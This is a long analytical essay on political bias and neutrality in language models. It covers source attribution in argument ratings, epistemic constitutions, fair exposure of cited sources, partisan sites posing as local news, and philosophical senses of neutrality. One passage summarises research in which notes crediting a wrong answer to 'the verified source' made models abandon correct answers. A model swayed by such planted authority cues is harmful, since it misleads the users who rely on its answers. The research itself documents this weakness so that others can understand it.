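Suppose each score were the sum of two numbers, one for the quality of the argument and one for how much the model favours the source. Changing the source would then move both arguments' scores by the same amount. If the security text lost 0.280 under CODEPINK because the model generally prefers College Republicans, the civil-rights text should have lost 0.280 too and scored about 0.44. It scored 0.742, a gain of 0.021. The difference between the two changes is −0.280 − 0.021, or about −0.30, whereas a fixed preference would make it zero. Statisticians call a nonzero difference of this kind an interaction. The limits of the scale can't easily explain it, because both civil-rights scores are well below 1.

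The effect of the name therefore depends on the argument attributed to it. Loi's explanation is that the model responds to how well the position fits the source, and a national-security case fits an anti-war group badly. He found something similar in Claude Sonnet 5, which rated the case for keeping the debt brake lower when it was attributed to the youth wing of the Greens than when it was attributed to young supporters of the FDP. But the models do not seem to apply the same penalty every time a source departs from its political side, since a comparison involving the AfD, a far-right German party, did not fit that rule.

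The study had no condition without a named source, so the 0.280 gap could mean that naming CODEPINK lowered the score, that naming College Republicans raised it, or both. Loi also did not vary fit separately from authenticity or expertise. The model's comments on the CODEPINK text included doubts that the group had written it, and those doubts may have lowered the score. But he read such comments for only five pairs, which he chose after collecting the data, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its rating. The gap is also one of the most striking of the study's 41 main comparisons, so it does not show the typical size of the effect.

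### The case for ignoring names

A developer could respond by training models to rate every argument as if it had no author. Whether an argument about the minimum wage is valid doesn't depend on whether a union or an employers' group makes it. The policy would also protect the Chinese critic of censorship, because the model would disregard her nationality.

Models also give too much credit to names that sound official. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the answers that the model had otherwise got right. When the researchers varied the wording for five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion caused the fewest errors and the "verified" version the most, so the models were responding to the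 authoritative tone as well as to the note itself. Most of the models were less easily swayed when a user who claimed to be an expert gave the same wrong answer. This matters for chatbots that search the web, because anyone can label a claim "verified" on a web page.

A rule that models should ignore names is also easy to test. A press release on the Zurich research, carried by the news service idw, suggests running a question with and without the source and treating a changed result as a likely sign of bias. It also suggests having the model score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately. Any consistent difference between the results with and without the source breaks the rule, so testers don't have to decide whether the source deserved its score.

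### Checking a claim and taking someone's word

Loi accepts this policy for claims that a model can check and rejects it for claims that it has to take on testimony. A reader can inspect a derivation line by line, and knowing the author's name adds nothing to that inspection. But much of the text a model reads describes things it cannot inspect, such as what happened at a meeting or how a company collected its data. For those claims, it matters whether the source was in a position to know and whether it had a reason to mislead. In Loi's view, a model that ignored these facts would not be neutral, because it would be leaving out evidence.

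*Labels, Sources and Routes* (November 2026) tested whether a model treats a proposed answer differently when the prompt says that the model wrote it. The paper reports that models rated answers labelled as their own about 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale of reliability, but corrected wrong answers every time under both labels. The label slightly affected the models' general impression of an answer, but didn't stop them from making a correction they were evidently able to make.

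Kumar and Chopra's trivia questions fit it less well. The models could answer most of them correctly, which is why the notes could reverse their answers, but a model can't check a date against its training data. It has to choose between what it learned in training and a conflicting claim in a new text, so some deference to a good encyclopedia would be sensible. The models' mistake was to accept the word "verified" with no indication of who had verified the claim.

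### Speaking against one's interest

A claim can be more credible when it goes against the position its source is expected to take. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, listeners have more reason to believe him than if he denies it. Loi takes the idea from the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who calls the habit of asking who is speaking and why "epistemic vigilance". The executive's admission is more credible because people seldom risk money, friends or a career on a claim they think is false.

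Knowing who is making a claim can make a large difference to how much a reader should believe it. Suppose an employers' association has a 95% chance of announcing that a minimum-wage rise will cost jobs if that is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. The announcement is only about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who began at even odds should become 54% confident in it. Suppose the association also has a 10% chance of announcing that the rise will *not* cost jobs if that is true, and a 2% chance if it is false. That announcement is five times as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who began at even odds should become 83% confident in it.

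Now suppose that forgers also circulate such announcements in the association's name, with a probability of 8% whether the claim is true or false. The probability of seeing an announcement becomes 18% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 64%. More forgery would bring her closer to 50%, where she began. Doubt about authorship can therefore remove the extra credibility a claim gains when its source speaks against interest. But it gives no reason to believe the claim less than if it had arrived unsigned, unless forgers are more likely to announce false claims than true ones.

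The models had to rate the strength of an argument, and doubt about who wrote an argument is not a flaw in it. A low score for the CODEPINK text is therefore hard to justify on the ground that CODEPINK may not have written it. Loi similarly objects that the explanations he read mixed doubt about the author with judgement of the argument, without stating how one affected the other. He does not say that models should always reward surprising positions, because the surprise may be fake or the speaker may have had nothing to lose.

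### Two constitutions

Loi thinks developers should write down how a model should handle such matters. Anthropic already trains its models on a "constitution", a set of written principles about harm and honesty. An "epistemic constitution" would add principles for weighing evidence, trusting sources and expressing confidence. It would govern only the procedures behind a model's ratings and claims, so it would not assume that the model has beliefs.

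Loi compares two ways of writing a constitution for a model. In a "Platonic" constitution, the designers set out a standard of reasoning they take to be correct and train the model to meet it. By default the model ignores sources, though a more sophisticated version could include exceptions, such as rules for when to credit an expert. A "Liberal" constitution sets conditions under which people can reason together and challenge each other, without privileging any one method of reasoning. It lets the model take account of sources if the model can state why. "Liberal" here does not refer to the political left.

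Loi defends the Liberal version mainly by arguing that nobody can write the Platonic rules in full. A conservative who argues for a progressive policy and a progressive who argues for a conservative one may suffer very different consequences, which vary with the country and the institution. A rule that gave both the same bonus would be wrong about one of them, and no list of exceptions could be complete.

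Loi's own draft has eight principles. A model should make its reasons and sources visible, express the right amount of confidence, represent disagreements fairly, and credit a speaker for sacrifices that bear on her reliability. It should also answer challenges with reasons, revise its methods for good reasons but not under mere pressure, and keep its judgements stable when only the framing changes. The draft also gives four "orientations" for what to look for: the speaker's expected position, what the speaker stands to lose by departing from it, whether the case calls for checking the claim or relying on testimony, and who is well placed to know. Loi adds that expectations about a speaker must come from documented commitments and public statements, not stereotypes. DeepSeek's treatment of "a person from China" would fail that condition because nationality doesn't document a person's commitments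 or statements.

### A proof, a witness and a funded study

The two constitutions agree about a mathematical proof. If the proof checker Lean accepts it, the author's reputation is irrelevant, and a model should give the same verdict on a student's proof as on a famous professor's. But until someone has checked a 200-page proof, its readers are taking the author's word that page 140 is right, and they may sensibly read the professor's proof before the student's. Whether a claim counts as testimony depends both on the kind of claim and on what the reader has the time and ability to check, so a document can stop being testimony as models become able to check it.

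Suppose instead that a woman reports seeing police fire first at a demonstration. A model can look for contradictions in her account, but the account's value depends mostly on where she was standing and whether she has a reason to lie. Under a strict rule against considering the source, the model would give her account the same weight as one from someone who heard about the event a hundred miles away. A Platonic designer could add a rule to ask how well a witness could see the event, much as courts do, and that would solve most of the problem. The Liberal model could also consider that she is a police officer's daughter who has publicly defended the force. But the more a model considers about a person's life, the more chances there are for stereotypes to affect its judgment. If it discounted her account because young women are supposedly excitable, it would commit the wrong that Fricker described,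 and it might afterwards give a respectable reason for doing so.

An industry-funded study should be judged on both its content and its source. Suppose a restaurant association pays for a study which finds that a higher minimum wage led to job losses. A model can check the arithmetic and the choice of comparison towns without knowing who paid, but it can't check other studies that the association may have commissioned and not published. If minimum wages had no effect and each study had a 5% chance of finding job losses by accident, an association that commissioned ten independent studies would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one such finding to publish.

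Loi recommends that in such cases the model judge the calculations without regard to the source, consider the source for whatever depends on trust, and show the user which parts it treated which way. This seems right, and it would also allow the association some credit if its study had found no job losses. But a fixed rule could achieve much of the same if it required the model to check whether the researchers behind every study, whoever funded it, had registered their plans and released all their results. That rule would be easier to audit and would also catch a union's unpublished studies. It would fail mainly for older studies, which often have no registration to check.

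### Who may reject a rule?

Because the Liberal constitution has no privileged standard, it needs another way to tell good rules from bad. Loi adapts one from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that a moral principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it, given the complaints each person could raise. In Loi's version, a model should follow a policy for forming beliefs that nobody who wants inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject. Concealing one's reasons fails this test because anyone who might need to correct them could complain.

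The word "reasonably" is hard to apply. Suppose a model gives climate scientists more weight than oil companies on the causes of global warming, and a sceptic rejects that policy as biased. Most people would call the rejection unreasonable, but they would be relying on a view of what counts as good evidence, and the Liberal constitution was supposed to avoid giving any such view special authority. Loi borrows part of an answer from Catherine Elgin, who ties what people can reasonably reject to the public standards of an inquiring community, which change as inquiry advances. This works fairly well for climate science, which has such a community, but people who disagree about abortion also disagree about which community's standards should apply.

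The test also gives a say only to people who share the goal of keeping inquiry healthy. That excludes a propaganda office, but someone has to decide who else it excludes. A religious believer who treats scripture as the highest evidence may sincerely want to cooperate. Ignoring her complaints would make the constitution look more Platonic than it claims to be, but counting them might let her veto rules that everyone else needs.

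Even if everyone qualifies, every available policy may give someone good reason to complain. The Chinese critic of censorship can object to a model that considers nationality, because she may not be heard. A reader misled by an industry-funded study can object to a model that ignores funding. A better policy might consider funding but not nationality, yet nationality is sometimes relevant, for instance when a witness describes a place that few foreigners have visited. Choosing a policy therefore requires comparing a serious loss for a few speakers with a small gain in accuracy for millions of readers. Loi follows Scanlon in refusing simply to add up gains and losses, but he doesn't explain how to compare them.

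Another worry is that a policy acceptable to everyone can still lead to false beliefs. Loi intends the test for judging procedures, and he accepts that two systems following the same norms might reach different verdicts. Different verdicts are tolerable in a community where people go on to argue with each other, but they are less helpful to a user who asks one chatbot whether a study is sound and acts on the reply.

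The Liberal constitution also loses the easy test that made ignoring names attractive. Loi accepts that a score that changes with the source is only a reason to look more closely. An auditor then has to establish whether the attribution was genuine, what the speaker gave up by taking the position, and whether that sacrifice is evidence of her reliability. Anyone can measure the 0.280 gap on the CODEPINK text by swapping two names, but to judge how much of it was justified, an auditor would also need the text's score with no name attached.

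## Which sources reach the answer?

A model can use only the sources it has. If a chatbot searches the web for research on the minimum wage and gets four pages from employers' groups, it may treat each page fairly and still give a one-sided answer. Much of the selection happens before the model starts writing, and the user sees only the final answer.

### Where a source can drop out

A source has to get through five stages to appear in an answer. Someone must write it and put it online, the website must let AI companies' software read it, a search must return it, the model must use it, and the answer must name it.

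Some sources are missing from the start because nobody wrote them down in a usable form. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers and little high-quality machine-readable text. Views that people express mainly in union meetings or on local radio also leave little usable text, whatever the language.

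Publishers can also try to keep AI companies out by posting instructions on their websites that tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away. During the 2024 US election campaign, VOA reported a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that two-thirds of "high quality" news sites were blocking AI models. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites carrying misinformation do, so AI models may end up relying more on the less reliable sites. Blocking doesn't always work, though. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that several chatbots seemed to ignore such instructions, and that publishers who licensed their content weren't guaranteed accurate citations either.

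The search stage favours some kinds of page over others. Many systems compare a numerical representation of the question with representations of stored passages, and *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) notes earlier findings that such software tends to pick short, superficial sources. Systems also differ considerably in which sites they cite. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real Google queries to several systems, including Google's AI Overviews and the now dated GPT-4o-mini with web search, and listed the 100 sites each cited most. Of the sites on either of these two systems' lists, only 24% were on both. GPT-4o-mini took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and reference sites and almost none from social media, while AI Overviews took about 10% from reference sites and 8.5% from social media.

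A page can appear in the list of sources without contributing much to the answer. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, sent 614 queries three times each to the web and app versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen, and analysed 160,860 citations. DeepSeek and Yuanbao mark where they use each source in the text, but 39.3% of the sources they listed never appeared there. A language model graded the citations from all four platforms and classed 55.1% as nominal, meaning that little of the source's content was recognisable in the answer. Many of the queries concerned products and services, not political disputes. The researchers' institute shares its name with the monitoring tool that collected the data, so it may have a commercial interest in the subject.

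Huang and colleagues measured use differently, by splitting each answer into single statements and estimating how much each cited source supported them. In AI Overviews, forums and social media scored 22 percentage points below the average of the sources cited beside them, and Wikipedia scored 5 points above it. Pages of under 200 words also scored far below average, but nearly all of that gap disappeared when the researchers averaged over all of a page's passages instead of taking the best match. A low score doesn't show that a source deserved more space, since the source may have repeated the others or strayed from the question.

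Finally, the answer may cite the wrong source, or cite the right one in a way that doesn't help the user. Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots invented links and also cited copies of articles instead of the originals, which credits one publisher with another's work. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that users need not only a citation but also a way to tell whether the source supports the particular claim and why the system chose it.

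Small disadvantages compound over the five stages. A source with an 80% chance of getting through each stage will reach the reader about 33% of the time, while one with a 70% chance will do so about 17% of the time. An audit of the final citations can show that a source is missing, but not where it dropped out. In the Icelandic study, a chatbot with web search answered 287 questions about the European Union and never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The cause could be blocked crawlers, the search engine's ranking or how the model selects sources, and each would need a different remedy.

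### Three standards of fair exposure

Researchers who study fairness in search results usually measure how much attention each source gets, which they call exposure. Let a(j) be the attention readers give to the citation in place j, and p(i, j) the probability that source i gets that place. The exposure of source i is then

E(i) = Σⱼ p(i, j) × a(j).

*When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots' citations. It assumes that every citation gets the same attention, which is convenient but probably wrong. Zhen and colleagues found that the first source in an answer accounted, on average, for a quarter of the references in the answer's text.

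*Equal exposure* requires E(i) to be the same for every relevant source. *Exposure in proportion to merit* requires E(i)/m(i) to be the same, where m(i) is a score for the source's quality or relevance. *Due weight* comes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which articles should represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, and may leave out the views of a tiny minority. Due weight applies to views, so it doesn't require an article to cite any particular source.

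Suppose 1,000 people ask whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and each answer can cite only one source. There are two reviews of the research, one from London scored 0.90 for merit and one from Chicago scored 0.88. A system that always cites the better source cites London all 1,000 times and never cites Chicago, although London's score is only about 2% higher, a difference that may well be smaller than the error in the scores.

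Under equal exposure, each review gets 500 citations. If citations are proportional to merit, London gets 0.90/1.78 of the 1,000, or about 506, and Chicago gets 494. Either rule lowers the average merit of the cited source only from 0.90 to 0.89. But both rules are fair only across the 1,000 answers, because each user still sees one review and has no way of knowing that someone else saw the other.

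Both rules give most of the citations to poor sources when there are enough of them. If 100 websites with a merit of 0.10 each are added, their combined merit is 10, compared with 1.78 for the two reviews. The proportional rule then gives the websites 849 of the 1,000 citations, and equal exposure gives them 980. Anyone who wanted more exposure could get it by setting up more websites. A minimum merit score would stop this, but publishers would dispute the minimum.

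Due weight would divide the citations differently. Suppose the London review finds job losses and the Chicago review finds little effect, and that 15 of 20 reliable reviews agree with Chicago. About 750 citations should then go to reviews that find little effect and 250 to reviews that find losses, even though London has the highest score. A single citation can't show this split, but the chatbot can add that most reviews disagree with the one it cites. If London and Chicago had agreed, citing either one would satisfy due weight, though the Chicago researchers might care a great deal which one the chatbot cited.

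Due weight seems the best of the three for users, since they want to know the state of the research and have no stake in which publisher gets the credit. It also avoids giving a poorly supported view equal space. But it depends heavily on how "reliable" is defined, and on counting independent sources instead of copies.

### Who sets the merit score?

Search engines already score pages by relevance, but this measures how well a page fits the question, and a well-written piece of propaganda can fit perfectly. Popularity is no better as a measure of credibility. Zhen and colleagues used a website score that combines factors such as the number of indexed pages and the age of the site's registration. Encyclopedias averaged 0.79 and government sites 0.37, and the researchers explicitly distinguish the score from credibility.

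If systems judged merit by citations, famous papers would gain exposure, collect more citations and so gain more exposure. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) lists several studies in which language models favoured senior or much-cited researchers, or scored papers partly by their authors' affiliations. Publishers can also tailor their writing to whatever score a system uses. In one experiment the paper describes, adding statistics, quotations and authoritative phrasing raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. In a later test, such methods were largely ineffective, and as more publishers used them, one publisher's gains came at the expense of others.

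A company that owns both a chatbot and a publisher has a reason to favour its own content. One site supplied 28.6% of the citations in Doubao's app, which Zhen and colleagues attribute to concentration around Douyin, a video platform. ByteDance owns both Doubao and Douyin. The concentration could be unintentional, since a company may find its own content easiest to search.

An AI company could let an outside rater decide which sources to use. NewsGuard says its journalists have rated more than 36,000 news sources since 2018 on nine "apolitical" criteria, and that about 12,000 count as generally reliable. Published criteria are better than a secret score because a publisher can see which ones it failed. But they shift the dispute to the rating itself. A partisan magazine now has to persuade the rater instead of readers, and its supporters will ask who chose the nine criteria and who applied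 them.

NewsGuard also has several commercial interests in this area. It sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, audits other companies' chatbots, and has launched its own chatbot that uses only sources it rates as reliable. These interests are a reason for an AI company to compare several raters with different owners, and to check how much its chatbot's answers change when it swaps one rater for another, though they don't make NewsGuard's ratings wrong.

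### Partisan sites that look like local news

In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of the sources that seven chatbots cited in answers about US elections. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. The rate was 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% each for Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok.

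Each chatbot's percentage is based on 24 answers, so a single answer changes it by about four points, and the differences in the middle of the list mean little. The overall rate doesn't show how often voters come across these sites, because NewsGuard designed the test around them. Only one of the 168 answers told the user that a cited site was partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source that the text itself named.

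Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. If fairness means equal exposure for the two groups, which had six sites each, this was unfair by a factor of three. But NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. If they had published three times as many articles, each article would have had about the same chance of being cited, and the gap might come from how much each side wrote rather than from any preference in the chatbots. If fairness means due weight, neither group would deserve much exposure as a source of news, however much it published.

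NPR found a similar network a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT's answers drew on the sites, whose origin is unknown, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

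A page about McCann's affordability plan closely matches that question, so a search engine that scores only relevance could reasonably rank it near the top. The local newspaper may have written nothing so specific, or may block crawlers. Google's results suggest that a company can filter out sites like the one hosting the McCann page. A label naming the site's owner, or saying that the owner is unknown, would also help, and nobody would have to decide that the page was false.

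In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, chatbots failed less often than search results and cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely the same rates. Some of the problem therefore comes from what is on the web.

Good sources don't guarantee a correct answer either. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* separates these faults and reports that Claude had the best average source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error, compared with about 9% for ChatGPT.

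### Sources written by AI

Language models have made it easy to produce web pages in bulk, and chatbots now cite them. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 English queries on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The queries came from people who had used AI search tools or a climate science chatbot. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, labelled 3,056 of these, or about 16%, as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

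The detector, Pangram, made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 that the researchers had generated. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, their true share would be about 23%. However, the researchers could not tell whether a model had written a page or had only corrected the author's grammar. The pages that Pangram labelled as AI-written included some from a US government archive of medical papers, and AI-written text isn't necessarily inaccurate.

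The greater concern for fairness between sources is the potential number of pages written by language models. One person with a language model can publish a hundred articles against raising the minimum wage, and a system that counts sources may treat them as a hundred independent sources. Their agreement adds almost no evidence, as with websites that copy a single study.

Raters will have difficulty covering all the websites cited. The 712 queries led to citations from 7,675 different websites, more than half of which appeared only once. The 25 most-cited sites, which a rater would check first, accounted for just 2.9% of the AI-generated pages.

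### A vetted collection or the open web

One way to avoid bad sources is to choose the sources in advance. Einarsson and colleagues compared this approach with open web search before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. They tested a chatbot for Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded information service at the University of Iceland. It answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive of expert articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and marked any cited source they thought unfit.

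Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually because they thought it untrustworthy. The figure for the archive was 6%, but the two aren't directly comparable because reviewers could object to an archive article only for being out of date. The archive's coverage was weaker. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and its answers addressed the question only 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the web. When the archive lacked the information needed, the chatbot's answer usually said so.

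Out of 100 questions, the web version would address roughly 60 without citing anything the reviewers objected to, and another 30 with at least one doubtful source. The archive would address about 48. The web therefore gives more good answers but also more bad ones, and the user can't easily tell them apart. Web answers with doubtful sources did not score detectably worse on addressing the question, staying within its scope or avoiding invented facts. A sensible compromise would be to use the archive where it covers the question, and otherwise to search the web and tell the user that nobody has vetted the sources.

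Asking the model to prefer sites on a list of trusted sources had much less effect. In a separate run, it raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. The list came from a fact-checking project whose own site was the most-cited source in the main study, and the reviewers objected to about 10% of the citations to that site.

The reviewers' judgements are open to dispute too. Using a national survey, Einarsson and colleagues found that only two of the cited outlets had nationalist-leaning audiences, and the reviewers had marked both as unfit. The public also gave the outlets that drew the most objections low ratings for independence from political interests, which the researchers take as support for the reviewers. They may be right, but reviewers who disliked nationalist politics would have produced much the same pattern. A better test would ask people on both sides of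 the EU question to review the same sources, and look at where they agreed.

### What balance costs

A developer may worry that giving sources fairer exposure will make answers worse. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied a related problem, which is how to choose documents so that a model's answers don't lean towards one political side or one gender overall. They changed the mix of documents at each place in the list and found that the lean of the answers was roughly a weighted sum of the lean at each place:

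B ≈ w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ.

Suppose a right-leaning document counts as +1 and a left-leaning one as −1, and the first and second positions in a list have weights of 0.5 and 0.2. With the right-leaning document first, the sum is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the answers lean right even though each side has one document. Putting the left-leaning document first for half the questions would cancel the effect. Actual weights differ between models, and a few are negative. The formula predicted results for new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings.

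Zhao and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that picks the most relevant documents while limiting the predicted lean. It reduced the lean substantially in most settings, and its documents were about as relevant as those chosen by a standard optimisation method with the same aim. Because both methods limit the lean, the comparison doesn't show how much relevance is lost by doing so. The relevance of the documents also doesn't measure the quality of the answer. The test questions had no single correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether balancing the documents made a model less accurate. A model that refused every question would have shown no lean, so the researchers recommend reporting how many questions a system answers.

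How much equal exposure lowers the average merit probably depends on the sources available on each side. Swapping the London review for the Chicago one on half the answers lowered the average by only 0.01. If the best source on one side had a merit of 0.90 and the best on the other 0.40, equal exposure would lower the average from 0.90 to 0.65. A developer can balance sources on the minimum wage with little loss of merit, because good economists have reached different conclusions. On whether human activity is warming the climate, a system that had to fill half its citations with dissenting sources would soon run out of good ones.

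## What neutrality between viewpoints can mean, and why the meanings conflict

A chatbot with good sources on every side of the abortion debate still has to choose how to respond. It could give each side equal space, give more space to the side with more supporters, or decline to answer. People have defended all three as neutral. Political philosophers faced the same problem when they asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and their distinctions apply fairly well to language models.

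### Procedure, aim and effect

John Rawls separated three senses of neutrality. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency. A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a general view of life and of right and wrong. It is neutral in effect if its actions do not make people more likely to adopt one doctrine than another. Rawls thought his own theory of justice was neutral in aim only. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) explains that he considered neutrality of effect impossible because schools and other institutions inevitably influence which ideas people take up.

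Suppose a developer who wants neither side of the abortion debate to gain instructs a chatbot to give each side 150 words of equal quality. The aim is neutral, and the procedure arguably is too. But if 1,000 undecided people read the answer and 600 of them then support one side, the effect is not neutral. The developer could weaken the more persuasive case until readers split evenly, but the chatbot would then be deliberately treating the two sides differently.

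A test of neutrality that looks only at intentions is also too easy to pass. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* gives the example of a state that grants special advantages to the majority religion because it expects this to strengthen its own authority, without judging the religion to be true. An AI company could likewise give majority opinions more room because that keeps subscribers, without wishing to promote those opinions. People in the minority would hardly call the result neutral.

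Patten proposes a further sense, neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state gives each way of life instead of how well each one does. A council that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if too few residents play cricket to hold a game. This sense suits chatbots because their treatment of each viewpoint is visible in the text, so anyone can examine it without knowing what the developer intended or tracking the effects on readers for months. But people still have to agree on what counts as equal treatment.

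### Neutrality by degrees

The philosopher Joseph Raz used a stricter definition, under which you are neutral only if you help or hinder the parties equally, and do so because the effect is equal. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, retells an example that Raz took from Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father for support in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. The father may be neutral, but the younger child has good reason to think him unfair.

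Whether someone is neutral depends on the baseline. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss the two candidates in a local election, one famous and the other unknown. The refusal helps neither candidate compared with having no chatbot, but it hinders the unknown one compared with a full answer about both. Raz thought there were no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' reasonable expectations could determine the baseline, but Iwasa points out that expectations also vary with people's assumptions.

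Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and researchers who want to approximate it in AI have built on that remark. Iwasa, however, reads him as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. The two positions are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only after someone has chosen a baseline and a way of measuring.

How close a policy is to neutral can depend on how we measure it, as an example from Iwasa shows. If one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, the state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa notes that the state could come close by supplying 1,000, because the distances would be 1,004, 994 and 999, although nobody wants that much. But this is close to neutral only if we compare the distances as ratios. If we subtract them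 instead, the gap between the best-served and worst-served citizen is 10 units at a supply of 1,000 and only 5 at a supply of 1. A chatbot that refuses every political question resembles the supply of 1,000 because it is about equally unhelpful to everyone.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their argument has four philosophical premises and two technical ones:

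1. Every answer on a political topic takes some position, and neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance.
2. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too.
3. Taking no position favours the stronger side.
4. Nobody can confirm that an action is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden.
5. Training data and human raters are biased, and nobody has found a way to remove bias completely.
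6. Models answer partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply.
7. So full political neutrality is impossible.

The point about tolerance rules out only a neutrality that claims to rest on no values. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that people can have non-neutral reasons for it. A country that stays out of a quarrel between two neighbours to keep the friendship of a third is still neutral in the quarrel. A developer can likewise be neutral between the two sides on abortion because it values free debate. Fisher and colleagues accept that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible on this basis.

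A chatbot that gives a moderate verdict, such as recommending legal abortion up to 12 weeks, still takes a position and disagrees with people on both sides. But a reply that explains what each side believes recommends no position, although its wording may favor one side. Whether the premise about silence holds depends on the baseline, as the election example shows, and the premise concerns effects more than treatment.

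Neutrality is easier to confirm in a chatbot than in a government. Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and compare their opinions afterwards, as Velez and colleagues did with basic income. Such an experiment can only show that an effect is smaller than some margin, and the developer's intentions may remain hidden. Still, neutrality could be possible even if it can't be proved.

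Some of the technical difficulties are serious. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of 11 models, the prompt's language accounted for about five times as much variation in the models' political neutral points as the choice of model did. The part of the language effect that differed by topic accounted for 6.4% of all the variation, while a fixed lean for each language accounted for only 1%, so a developer can't fix the problem with a single correction for each language. All the models received the same translated prompts, so some of the effect could come from the translators' wording rather than the languages themselves.

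Randomness matters most when a reply presents only one view. If a chatbot argues for legal abortion in half its replies and against it in the other half, it is neutral on average, but every user gets a one-sided answer. If each reply covers both sides, chance affects the balance much less.

The argument therefore shows that a language model cannot be neutral in every sense, towards every doctrine and in every reply at once, but it does not rule out treating a few named positions equally, within a stated tolerance.

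### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues suggest eight ways to come closer to neutrality. Four apply to a single reply, three to one system's overall behaviour, and one to all available systems. In the formal conditions below, M(x) is system M's reply to question x.

| Technique | Formal condition | In practice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The system gives no answer | Users may miss facts they need, such as their rights |
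| Avoidance | dist(M(x), y*) > k | The reply is related to the question but stays a set distance, k, from a direct answer, y* | It can confuse users or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The reply presents all m reasonable views | It can be long, and people dispute what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | The reply takes a side and describes its own bias, b(i) | It can still influence people |
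| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | Replies stay similar when details of the user or topic change from K to L | Users lose personalised help |
| Reflective neutrality | User Uⱼ gets system Mⱼ | The system mirrors each user's leaning, j | It can reinforce that leaning |
| System transparency | Mᵢ comes with B(i) | The developer describes the system's overall bias, B(i) | Knowing about a bias doesn't remove its influence |
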